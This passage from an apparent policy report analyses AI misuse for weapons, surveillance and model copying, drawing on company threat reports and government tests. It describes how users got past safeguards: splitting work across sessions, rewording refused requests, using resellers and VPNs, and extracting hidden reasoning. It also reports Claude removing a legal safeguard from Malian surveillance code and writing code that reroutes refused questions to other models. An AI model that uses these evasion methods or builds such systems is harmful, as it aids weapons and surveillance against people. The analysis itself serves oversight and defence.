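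Fine-tuning a model of this size would cost far more than the small runs described above, but it may be unnecessary for some forbidden uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

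However, the user may have to accept a weaker model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* compared K3 with several Claude models on simulated military and intelligence tasks. Sonnet 5 was the weakest Claude model overall, behind Opus 5 and two Mythos models.

| Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Best Claude result |
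|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photo, median error | 385 km | 384 km | 37 km |
| Photos placed within 1 km | 16.7% | 9.9% | 23.7% |
| Locating a writer's home from posts, median error | 26.4 km | 31.3 km | 20.1 km |
| Simulated drone strikes on a vehicle, all settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Simulated drops within 5 m of a still target | 83% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Simulated drops within 5 m of a moving target | 53% | Under half | 77% |

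How much performance a user loses with K3 depends heavily on the task. Someone using K3 to locate people from their posts would lose little accuracy. With photos, K3's median error was about ten times that of the best Claude model, but it placed 70% as many photos within a kilometre of the correct location. The gap was widest in drone strikes, where Opus 5's success rate was more than twelve times K3's. K3 hit the target in about nine of 540 launches (1.6%), and nearly all of those hits were on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle. In the hardest drop test, with a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and K3 on almost none.

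These scores do not show how well a real weapon would work. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and no model had to work with actual hardware. But each model worked alone, without internet access or existing guidance software, and had only a fixed number of trial flights. A real developer could correct a model's mistakes and reuse other people's code. For this reason, Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The scores also measure what Claude can do, which is more than customers can get from it if classifiers block their requests, so those customers lose nothing by switching to K3.

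Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells hosted models that compete with K3 and uses the results to argue for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments. The joint government test gives some independent support for the ranking, though only in cybersecurity. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so these results also compare the models' abilities, not what ordinary customers can get from them.

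On simpler tasks, users who lose access to a closed model and switch to an open-weight one fall only a few months behind. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on 70 narrow cyber tasks, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones.

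## Weapons developers who used Claude

Outsiders discovered ChatBIT by reading its developers' papers, and Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia's computers in captured Russian weapons. The maker of a hosted model can learn of a forbidden use much sooner, because users have to send it their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes six groups that used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia.

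Four of the six groups worked directly on weapons, while the other two gathered intelligence or bought goods. The four already had the expertise and hardware they needed, and used Claude mainly to save programmers' and technical writers' time. None of the six used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

### The rocket builders in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area, which makes a connection likely but does not prove one.

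The cell wanted guidance software and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work. For the rocket, they started with a free autopilot program and a cheap computer of the kind found in phones, so Claude was one of several civilian products in the project.

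The cell fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon and mentions no flight of either missile. The failure is weak evidence of how useful Claude was, because new rockets fail for many reasons and Anthropic saw only part of the programme. The members' quick return to Claude suggests that they valued its help.

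Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built a simulator that runs offline without Claude or commercial engineering software. Its members can keep testing guidance code, but they must write and correct it themselves or find another model to do it.

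### A drone swarm by Russian freelancers

The Russian group was probably a small team of freelancers who took both civilian and military work. They set out to build a swarm of first-person-view attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without human approval. Russia's V2U drone can already search for a target alone, but the freelancers also wanted their drones to share information and keep coordinating after losing some of the swarm. A small language model on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return.

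The team trained the vision software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". "Person" was one of the classes the drone could select as a target. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no test flight. The team claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two state funding bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

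The team first got around Anthropic's block on Russian users by sending its traffic through rented servers abroad, and opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026. The weapons work began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned the accounts by the end of August, so that work lasted three and a half months at most. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. An investigator who looked at any of those eight would have found no problem except that the user was in Russia.

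Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, so either the safeguards rarely triggered or the published account omits the refusals. The ban ended Claude's help, but Claude Code had already saved its work in the team's own files, where Anthropic could not delete it.

### Software for suppressing air defences

A user in China built a program of about 16 modules to plan the jamming of an opponent's radars and the suppression of its air defences. The program estimated what each radar could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and Patriot missile batteries. These targets left little doubt that the program had a military purpose, although modelling radar coverage also has civilian and academic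 uses.

The program went through 12 versions. Planning software can be useful without a field test, so this project may have come closer to practical use than the rocket did. The software's value would depend on how accurately it described real radars and missiles, and Anthropic published no test of that. The company cautions that its count of weapon systems named in the conversations shows what interested the user, not what the software could do.

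Account details and conversations flagged by the safeguards linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army academy whose researchers helped build ChatBIT. The user also ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the program, so the program still had an AI model after the ban. The user had risked holding an account with an American company despite already having that model, which suggests that Claude was noticeably better at some of the work.

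Another user in China drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, apparently to win approval for a product for the Chinese navy. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry. After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert and criticise the proposal, then used the criticism to improve the next version. Anthropic banned the account but could not identify the company or institute behind it.

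### Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces

All four weapons groups divided their work among many sessions to hide what they were building. The best available comparison between open and disguised requests comes from an Iranian hacker who used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when the hacker broke the project into small tasks that resembled ordinary web development and spread them over later sessions.

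Anthropic gives neither the number of requests nor a refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the difference is unknown. A patient user could get past even a 90% refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse a rewording too. A long run of refusals may also attract an investigator.

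Splitting a project across conversations works because refusal training and classifiers mainly assess the current conversation. Missiles and civilian products need much of the same code, so if the user leaves out the purpose, the safeguards may be right to allow each answer. Splitting is therefore not a jailbreak, and tests that count successful jailbreaks, like those of Timm and colleagues, do not measure it.

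The method also requires someone who knows how to divide a weapon into parts, keep the parts compatible and assemble them. Claude cannot point out a flaw in a design it never sees as a whole. Splitting therefore suits trained engineers better than novices, which fits the backgrounds of the four weapons groups.

Purchasing is even harder to recognise. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and write tender documents, all routine office work. The emails to suppliers described the buyer vaguely as a research organisation. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Anyone who read the emails alongside the briefings could see the purpose of the purchases.

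Users in the surveillance and propaganda cases reacted to refusals in similar ways:

| User | What Claude refused | What the user got or did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian hacker | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Asked for small web-development tasks |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Got help with many of their surveillance tools |
| User linked to the Chinese police | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Reworded the request and got guidance naming ten citizens to "control" |
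| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |

The refusals did some good. The propagandist wanted the security forces to act against the people named, and a story without names is less likely to get a particular person arrested. But in the police case the refusal achieved almost nothing, because the user got an equally dangerous document by asking again.

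### From detection to a ban

To enforce its rules, Anthropic has to piece together work that a user has split up. Some leads come from classifiers that flag suspicious conversations and from other automated checks that look for connection patterns typical of users hiding their location. Other leads come from outside the company. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the propagandist, and OpenAI passed on a tip that led to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya. Anthropic found the weapons developers through its own investigations.

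A flag alone is rarely enough to justify a ban. Suppose 100,000 users write flight software and ten of them are building weapons. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 1,000 innocent users. People therefore have to examine the flagged accounts and compare sessions to work out what each user is building.

Investigators also look for the user's other accounts. Two of the Chinese surveillance operations, for example, sent traffic through the same commercial VPN server. Investigators then try to identify the organisation behind the accounts and say how confident they are. Anthropic had "high confidence" that two Iranian units worked for paramilitary and domestic security bodies, but only "low confidence" that a recruiter targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

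Anthropic then bans every account it can link to the group, which is what it means when it says it "disrupted" a weapons operation. It also passes information to other AI companies, because a user who loses access to Claude may already have an account elsewhere.

Anthropic used what it learned from the weapons cases to add classifiers that block requests related to weapons development and powerful explosives. The company had not identified this kind of misuse when it published its previous threat report in November 2025, so at most ten months passed between identifying it and introducing the classifiers. It has published no figures on how well they work. Anthropic expects them to be imperfect because civilian engineers need many of the same skills, but considers them better than having no filter.

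A banned user can return by opening another account. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the servers that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities.

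The classifier had a more lasting effect than the ban. The operator changed the platform to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to more permissive models, so the researchers no longer had to choose another model themselves. The operator also tested that none of these questions reached Claude. Researchers on the virus project continued to use Claude to edit documents that stressed how their changes weakened the virus.

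Anthropic can now require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check. This makes it harder for banned users to return, but they can still borrow an identity or steal access. One hacker attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. In such cases the account belongs to a victim, so replacing the stolen key is more appropriate than banning the account.

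### What bans left running

Someone, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for Lakana 360, a new surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but Claude removed that requirement from the dossier-writing part of the program at the builder's request. The intelligence service kept the platform after Anthropic banned the builder.

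The platform and its models run on the service's own computers. The ban stopped the developers from using Claude to design new features or fix faults, but the finished system never needed to contact Anthropic, much like a DJI drone that flies without support from its maker.

An earlier ban can achieve more. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic detected the platform before it became operational. The developers could still continue with another model, but they had not yet delivered a working system to a customer.

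The Yemeni cell was somewhere in between. It kept its simulator and presumably its code, but lost Claude while it was still trying to understand a failed test. That loss could matter because development is largely finding and correcting mistakes, though it matters less if the cell can switch to an open-weight model.

Weapons makers also need materials and manufacturing equipment, which no model supplies. Anthropic expects these to remain an important limit for now. Lakana 360, by contrast, was mostly software, and its user was a state agency that could get access to the phone networks. A surveillance project can therefore turn a model's help into a working system more directly than a rocket programme can.

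### One company's selection of cases

Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". It does not say how many weapons developers it has banned, and it cannot know how many it has missed. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely praised the disclosure, but notes the lack of broader figures on the scale of misuse.

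The company picked striking cases, so the average offender is probably less capable than the offenders in these cases. It could also pick only from offenders it had caught, which makes misuse look rarer than it is. A group that split its work well enough to escape notice would not appear. We therefore cannot use the six cases to estimate how often splitting succeeds, or how long an average weapons project survives before a ban.

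Anthropic has published partial counts for other kinds of misuse. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), about 560 of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse (67.3%) used AI to write malware. In biology, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search for weapons work would show whether the six cases are nearly all of them or a small sample.

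The company also sees only what users type, not what they do in their workshops. Users lie about themselves, as the supposed American manufacturer did, and may exaggerate their backing. Journalists or outside researchers had independently found the same organisations in some of the surveillance and propaganda cases, but Anthropic cites no such confirmation for the weapons cases.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes outside experts' scepticism about an earlier Anthropic report that Chinese hackers had used Claude to run attacks largely without human help. They accepted that AI had done much of the work but thought Anthropic had played down the human role. Anthropic's claim about the weapons cases is more modest, since people directed the work throughout and the company reports a failed test and no finished weapon.

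The cases support Anthropic's argument for controls on advanced chips, which gives it a reason to publicize them. But admitting that weapons developers used its product for months is embarrassing, which makes the basic facts more believable. The embarrassment may also discourage other companies from publishing similar cases. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, told followers that the public knew of these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. Agranovich expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

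### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024 and draws a less dramatic conclusion from them. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that abusers were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network that apparently operated from Cambodia used AI to work faster and make fewer errors. Abusers also increasingly combined several models, so a ban by one company would remove only some of their tools.

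Other factors often decided whether an operation succeeded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one batch of AI-written social media posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting account was. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who seem not to have known whom they were working for, wrote much of its published material themselves.

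Anthropic's cases partly fit this pattern. The weapons developers were building familiar kinds of weapons with equipment they already had. Hackers still relied mainly on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and known types of software flaws. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but was not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

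A large enough time saving can still decide whether a project happens. One consultant with a Claude subscription did engineering work in Mali that would normally need a team. The same increase in speed could help a rocket builder, who may well be held back by a shortage of engineers who can write guidance software, much more than propagandists, who can already write posts but struggle to get people to read them. How much more is unknown, because neither company has measured how long these users would have taken without AI.

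OpenAI's evidence has the same weakness as Anthropic's. The company warns that its estimates of the harm done by scams rest mainly on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. But users' prompts can also show what happened after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the wider programme had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, most of them apparently Chinese.

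## Copying and resale of American models in China

Five of the six groups in Anthropic's weapons cases were breaking the company's rules by using Claude at all, because it does not let anyone in China or Russia use the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, RTÉ reports, though some people there reach American chatbots through a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from another country. Resellers also supply Chinese users with accounts that look foreign, and the maker of a hosted model sees only the account. That undermines a regional rule, which should otherwise be easier to enforce than a ban on weapons work because a user's location is less ambiguous than the purpose of a piece of code. A missile and a delivery drone, for example, need similar code.

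### The regional rule and the resellers

Chinese companies had kept their access to Anthropic's models through subsidiaries in other countries, despite its ban on sales to unsupported regions. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any entity more than half owned by companies from those regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder notes that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

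To apply such a rule, a company can check where a connection comes from, who pays and who the user is. Each check can miss the person typing, because the connection shows only the location of the last computer in the chain, the payment card shows only who pays, and a passport shows only who opened the account.

According to Anthropic, proxy services known as "transfer stations" resell access to Claude in China. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. They pass on their customers' requests through computers in countries where Claude is available. A user in China only has to deal with the reseller. One relay that Anthropic investigated had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

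Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with the models and sell them as training data, often without telling the customers. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. Another company, MiniMax, allegedly used a shell company to run its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

### How distillation copies a skill

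Suppose a team wants to use distillation to make a small model that explains computer code. It sends 10,000 short programs to a strong model, saves the summary of each one, and fine-tunes the small model on the pairs, which teaches it this task and little else. If each program and its summary total 1,000 tokens, the whole set is 10 million tokens and costs $50 at an assumed price of $5 per million.

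A student model usually learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its answers. Suppose three pens cost $2 and the question is what twelve cost. The answer, "$8", is only one number, while the steps, "twelve pens are four groups of three, and each group costs $2", show a method that works for other quantities. For this reason, Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

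Banning a user stops further copying, but the user still has the answers saved on their own computers, and a model already trained on those answers runs without the original. American export controls do not help either, because they restrict the chips needed to train advanced models but not the text those models produce, as TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* points out.

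Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations barely cover those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. It has not published how large this effect is.

### Military papers on distillation

Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, who had also written about ChatBIT, analysed more than 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Reuters found about two dozen further cases. The story, which MyJoyOnline carried, describes four systems in some detail:

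| Researchers | American teacher model | Purpose of the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare | GPT-3.5 | Processing source code inside military networks |
| North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting social media posts for monitoring and moderation |
| National University of Defense Technology | None named | Analysing live video on drones that have lost contact |
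| Academy of Military Science | None named | Recognising targets in simulated operations at sea |

The review shows that distillation is common in Chinese military research, but not all 80 documents necessarily involved American models. The drone and naval teams shrank image-recognition models to fit small computers, and they may have started from Chinese or open-weight models.

Researchers at Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used distillation, having GPT-3.5 summarise software code and training a Chinese model on the summaries. The new model runs entirely inside the military's networks, where OpenAI could not have disabled it even if it had discovered the work right away. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions.

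The American models were old. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022, and the unit published its paper in 2025. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, dates from March 2024. Research takes time to publish, and a cheap, old model can summarise code or label posts well enough. These explanations are simpler than the possibility that regional limits kept the researchers from using newer models. The user with links to the Academy of Military Science who planned attacks on air defences had direct access to Claude, so the papers may understate what military researchers can use.

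Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system" but does not make its users independent of the most advanced models. Some Chinese military researchers now worry that rivals could use distillation to copy their own models' abilities. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed a method for concealing the information in a model's answers that a rival could use to copy the model.

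### The operation linked to Alibaba

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. The numbers it published in September were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
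| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals measure use of Claude, and only some of the exchanges became training examples. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal research tools, and Zhipu used it mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Some of the apparent growth since February may come from Anthropic getting better at linking accounts to companies, but the change is still large. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure as just over 150,000, about an eightieth of what Anthropic counted in two weeks of July.

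Anthropic calls Alibaba's operation the largest of its kind that it has measured. Operators affiliated with the company made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competing companies were using the same resellers.

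Anthropic had already described the operation in a June letter to US senators, reporting nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The later total of 151 million means either that the operation grew rapidly or that Anthropic had at first found only part of it. The later count runs through July, so the copying seems to have continued after the accusation.

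At its peak, the operation generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. A company can spot such accounts by their volume, although some lawful automated programs are just as busy. Moonshot spread its requests much more thinly. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day, so each account on its own would look like an ordinary customer.

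Anthropic has tried to make the copied text less useful. Copiers had found ways to recover Claude's full reasoning, and one company tested more than 12,000 different requests to see which would work. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifiers that detect such requests. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to draw out hidden reasoning. It has not published a success rate for either measure.

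### Chinese services that used Claude's answers

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude, displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through outside programming tools.

If Anthropic is right, some military and police users reached Claude without knowing it, because Chinese AI products forwarded their requests. One user, probably affiliated with the PLA, asked Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from a computer operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Blocking such users from Claude would normally push them towards a Chinese product, but these users still reached Claude through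 one.

By forwarding its customers' requests, Moonshot also exposed their secrets to an American company. The Russian operator's requests contained working passwords for a government database, and an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and passwords from several other companies. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

### What the accused companies say

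Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not replied by the time Bloomberg published its story, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not answered questions about the June letter when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. That report quoted Tian Feng accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and preserve its monopoly. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also later accused.

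On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

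The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that his company uses it to improve its own models. Anthropic objects to copying without permission and to the fake accounts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that critics called this hypocritical because Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's writing and had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over illegally downloaded books. The criticism weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, but not its claim that the fake accounts existed.

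Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible, but it has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot easily check the accusations. According to Mahmood, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February memo to Congress. Google has reported attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security. The general pattern is more believable because three companies with separate records have made similar reports, though all three compete with the accused.

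Claims about particular models need more evidence. In July the Trump administration said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied it, and researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mainly concerns a different model, Opus, so it does not settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable.

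### Biologists who reached Claude through resellers

The biology platform whose operator returned within days of a ban shows how a reseller can weaken classifiers as well as regional limits. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. Claude itself wrote much of the code for this rerouting, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. With this setup, a classifier makes the answers to dangerous questions worse only to the extent that the second model is worse than Claude.

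The classifiers were more effective in another case. A researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks planning experiments that could have made a pathogen more dangerous, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so every exchange was with Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic itself estimates that the help was mostly clerical, such as data analysis and ideas for studies, but it had no comparison with what the researcher could have done without Claude.

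Zhipu made a similar choice when it tried to copy American models' hacking skills. It gave up on Fable after the safeguards made what it collected less useful, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

Classifiers offer less protection when the danger depends on the user's intentions. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The stated aim was to make an organism less harmful, so the classifiers did not block it, although the same knowledge could help someone make an organism more harmful. Two other researchers worked on substances that could become medicines or poisons, and the classifiers mostly allowed this by design.

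### What the regional limits achieve

The access limits do not keep Chinese companies or researchers out. Just Security reports that Microsoft saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems as early as 2024. Using a VPN or a reseller account requires no technical skill, so people were already routinely bypassing the limits when Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in 2025.

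The limits impose some cost, because copiers need thousands of accounts, foreign connections and a supply of payment cards, and they lose accounts to bans. Nobody has published how much they spend, and when they use a stolen card or access key, its owner pays part of the bill. The cost probably matters little to Alibaba and more to a small research team.

Bans seem to cause only short delays, judging by how fast the biology platform and Alibaba's operators recovered. A short interruption does little to stop a user who has already collected enough answers to train a model.

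The regional limits are most useful as grounds for a ban. Anthropic banned the accounts of the two researchers working on possible poisons because it could show that they were using Claude from an unsupported region. Its classifiers had let the work through, and it could not prove that the researchers meant harm. Hidden locations and disposable email addresses also draw investigators' attention to accounts whose requests look harmless.

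Resellers spoil some of this evidence. They mix many customers in one account, and the biology platform also used a service that kept no record of the conversations. An investigator may then know that somebody broke the rule, but not who it was or what they were working on.

Accusations don't seem to deter large companies either. In May 2026, Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plans would worry China's AI laboratories. Anthropic's counts for the next three months support that view.

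### What stricter identity checks would cost

Anthropic cannot draw up a whitelist as Ukraine did for Starlink, because almost anyone in the countries it serves can lawfully be a customer. The closest equivalent would be to verify the identity of every user, not only those whose accounts look suspicious.

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use. Nobody has published figures on how stricter checks would affect lawful users, but a rough calculation shows why it matters whom a company checks. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and 1% of lawful users fail an identity check because they lack an accepted document or the software misreads it. Checking everyone would lock out about 100,000 lawful users. Checking only 200,000 suspicious accounts, 25,000 of them fake, would lock out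 about 1,750.

Universal identity checks would also take away privacy from people with good reasons to protect it, such as journalists and dissidents. The company would have to store or process millions of identity documents, which would attract thieves. Keeping more records of conversations would help investigators spot resale, but businesses that handle medical or legal secrets may need a service that keeps none.

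Determined users could still get around an identity check by paying to use other people's identities. Some Ukrainians allegedly accepted $30 to register a Starlink terminal. At that price, 25,000 identities would cost $750,000, a small sum for Alibaba but far too much for most individual researchers. An identity check would also fail to stop someone using a stolen access key, because the key's real owner has already passed the check.

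Anthropic proposes offering its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users whose identity and institution it can verify. Most customers would not face these checks, but independent scientists and small laboratories might struggle to qualify. The checks would do little to prevent distillation, because the copiers mainly wanted programming and reasoning skills, which ordinary customers use every day.

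## How long the best-protected models withstand testers

A company can use an identity check to learn who opened an account, but it still depends on refusal training and classifiers to keep that person from getting dangerous help. Known cases of misuse are a poor guide to how strong these safeguards are, because a company learns only of the users it catches. Testers can measure the safeguards more directly by attacking a model and recording how many hours or dollars a jailbreak takes.

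### Hours of expert work

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and measure how many hours they need to find a universal jailbreak that reliably gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025 they had succeeded against every system tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

The largest difference was between two systems released six months apart. The first withstood testers seeking help with biological misuse for 10 minutes, and the second for more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The attack used on the first system was already public and succeeded 98% of the time, while the second required a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

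The fortyfold figure probably overstates how fast a typical model improved. The Institute does not name the developers, so part of the difference may be between two companies rather than two dates. Other comparisons show how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to release date:

| What differed | Shortest time to a universal jailbreak | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
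| Company, both models recent | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (hosted) |

The type of request matters because developers build some classifiers to catch only one kind of misuse. Biological misuse may also be easier to block than other kinds, since fewer ordinary users need the same answers. Even so, some models answered certain malicious requests from the testers without a jailbreak.

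More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, Xander Davies attributes the gains in resistance to companies' spending on classifiers and extra training. Davies also calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

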